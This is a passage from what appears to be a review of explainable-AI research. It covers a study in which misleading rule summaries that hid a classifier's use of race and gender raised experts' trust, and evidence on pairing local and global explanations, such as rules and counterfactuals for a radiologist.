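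Most of the rules in these experiments were written for the study or explained single decisions. Someone summarizing a whole classifier can leave out more. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, found that experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust a classifier if they saw a misleading rule summary that omitted the classifier's use of race and gender.

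Showing local and global explanations together may help, because people use them differently. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* lists a study in which people felt they understood a model better with both than with either one alone. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants judged models from image explanations. About as many based their trust on the global image as on the images for single cases, and people generally trusted the more certain model more. A radiologist might use a rule to judge whether a model's general criteria make sense, and a counterfactual to identify the finding that decided a particular case. The evidence so far comes from image explanations and self-reported understanding, so it doesn't show whether combining concept rules with counterfactuals helps people make correct diagnoses.
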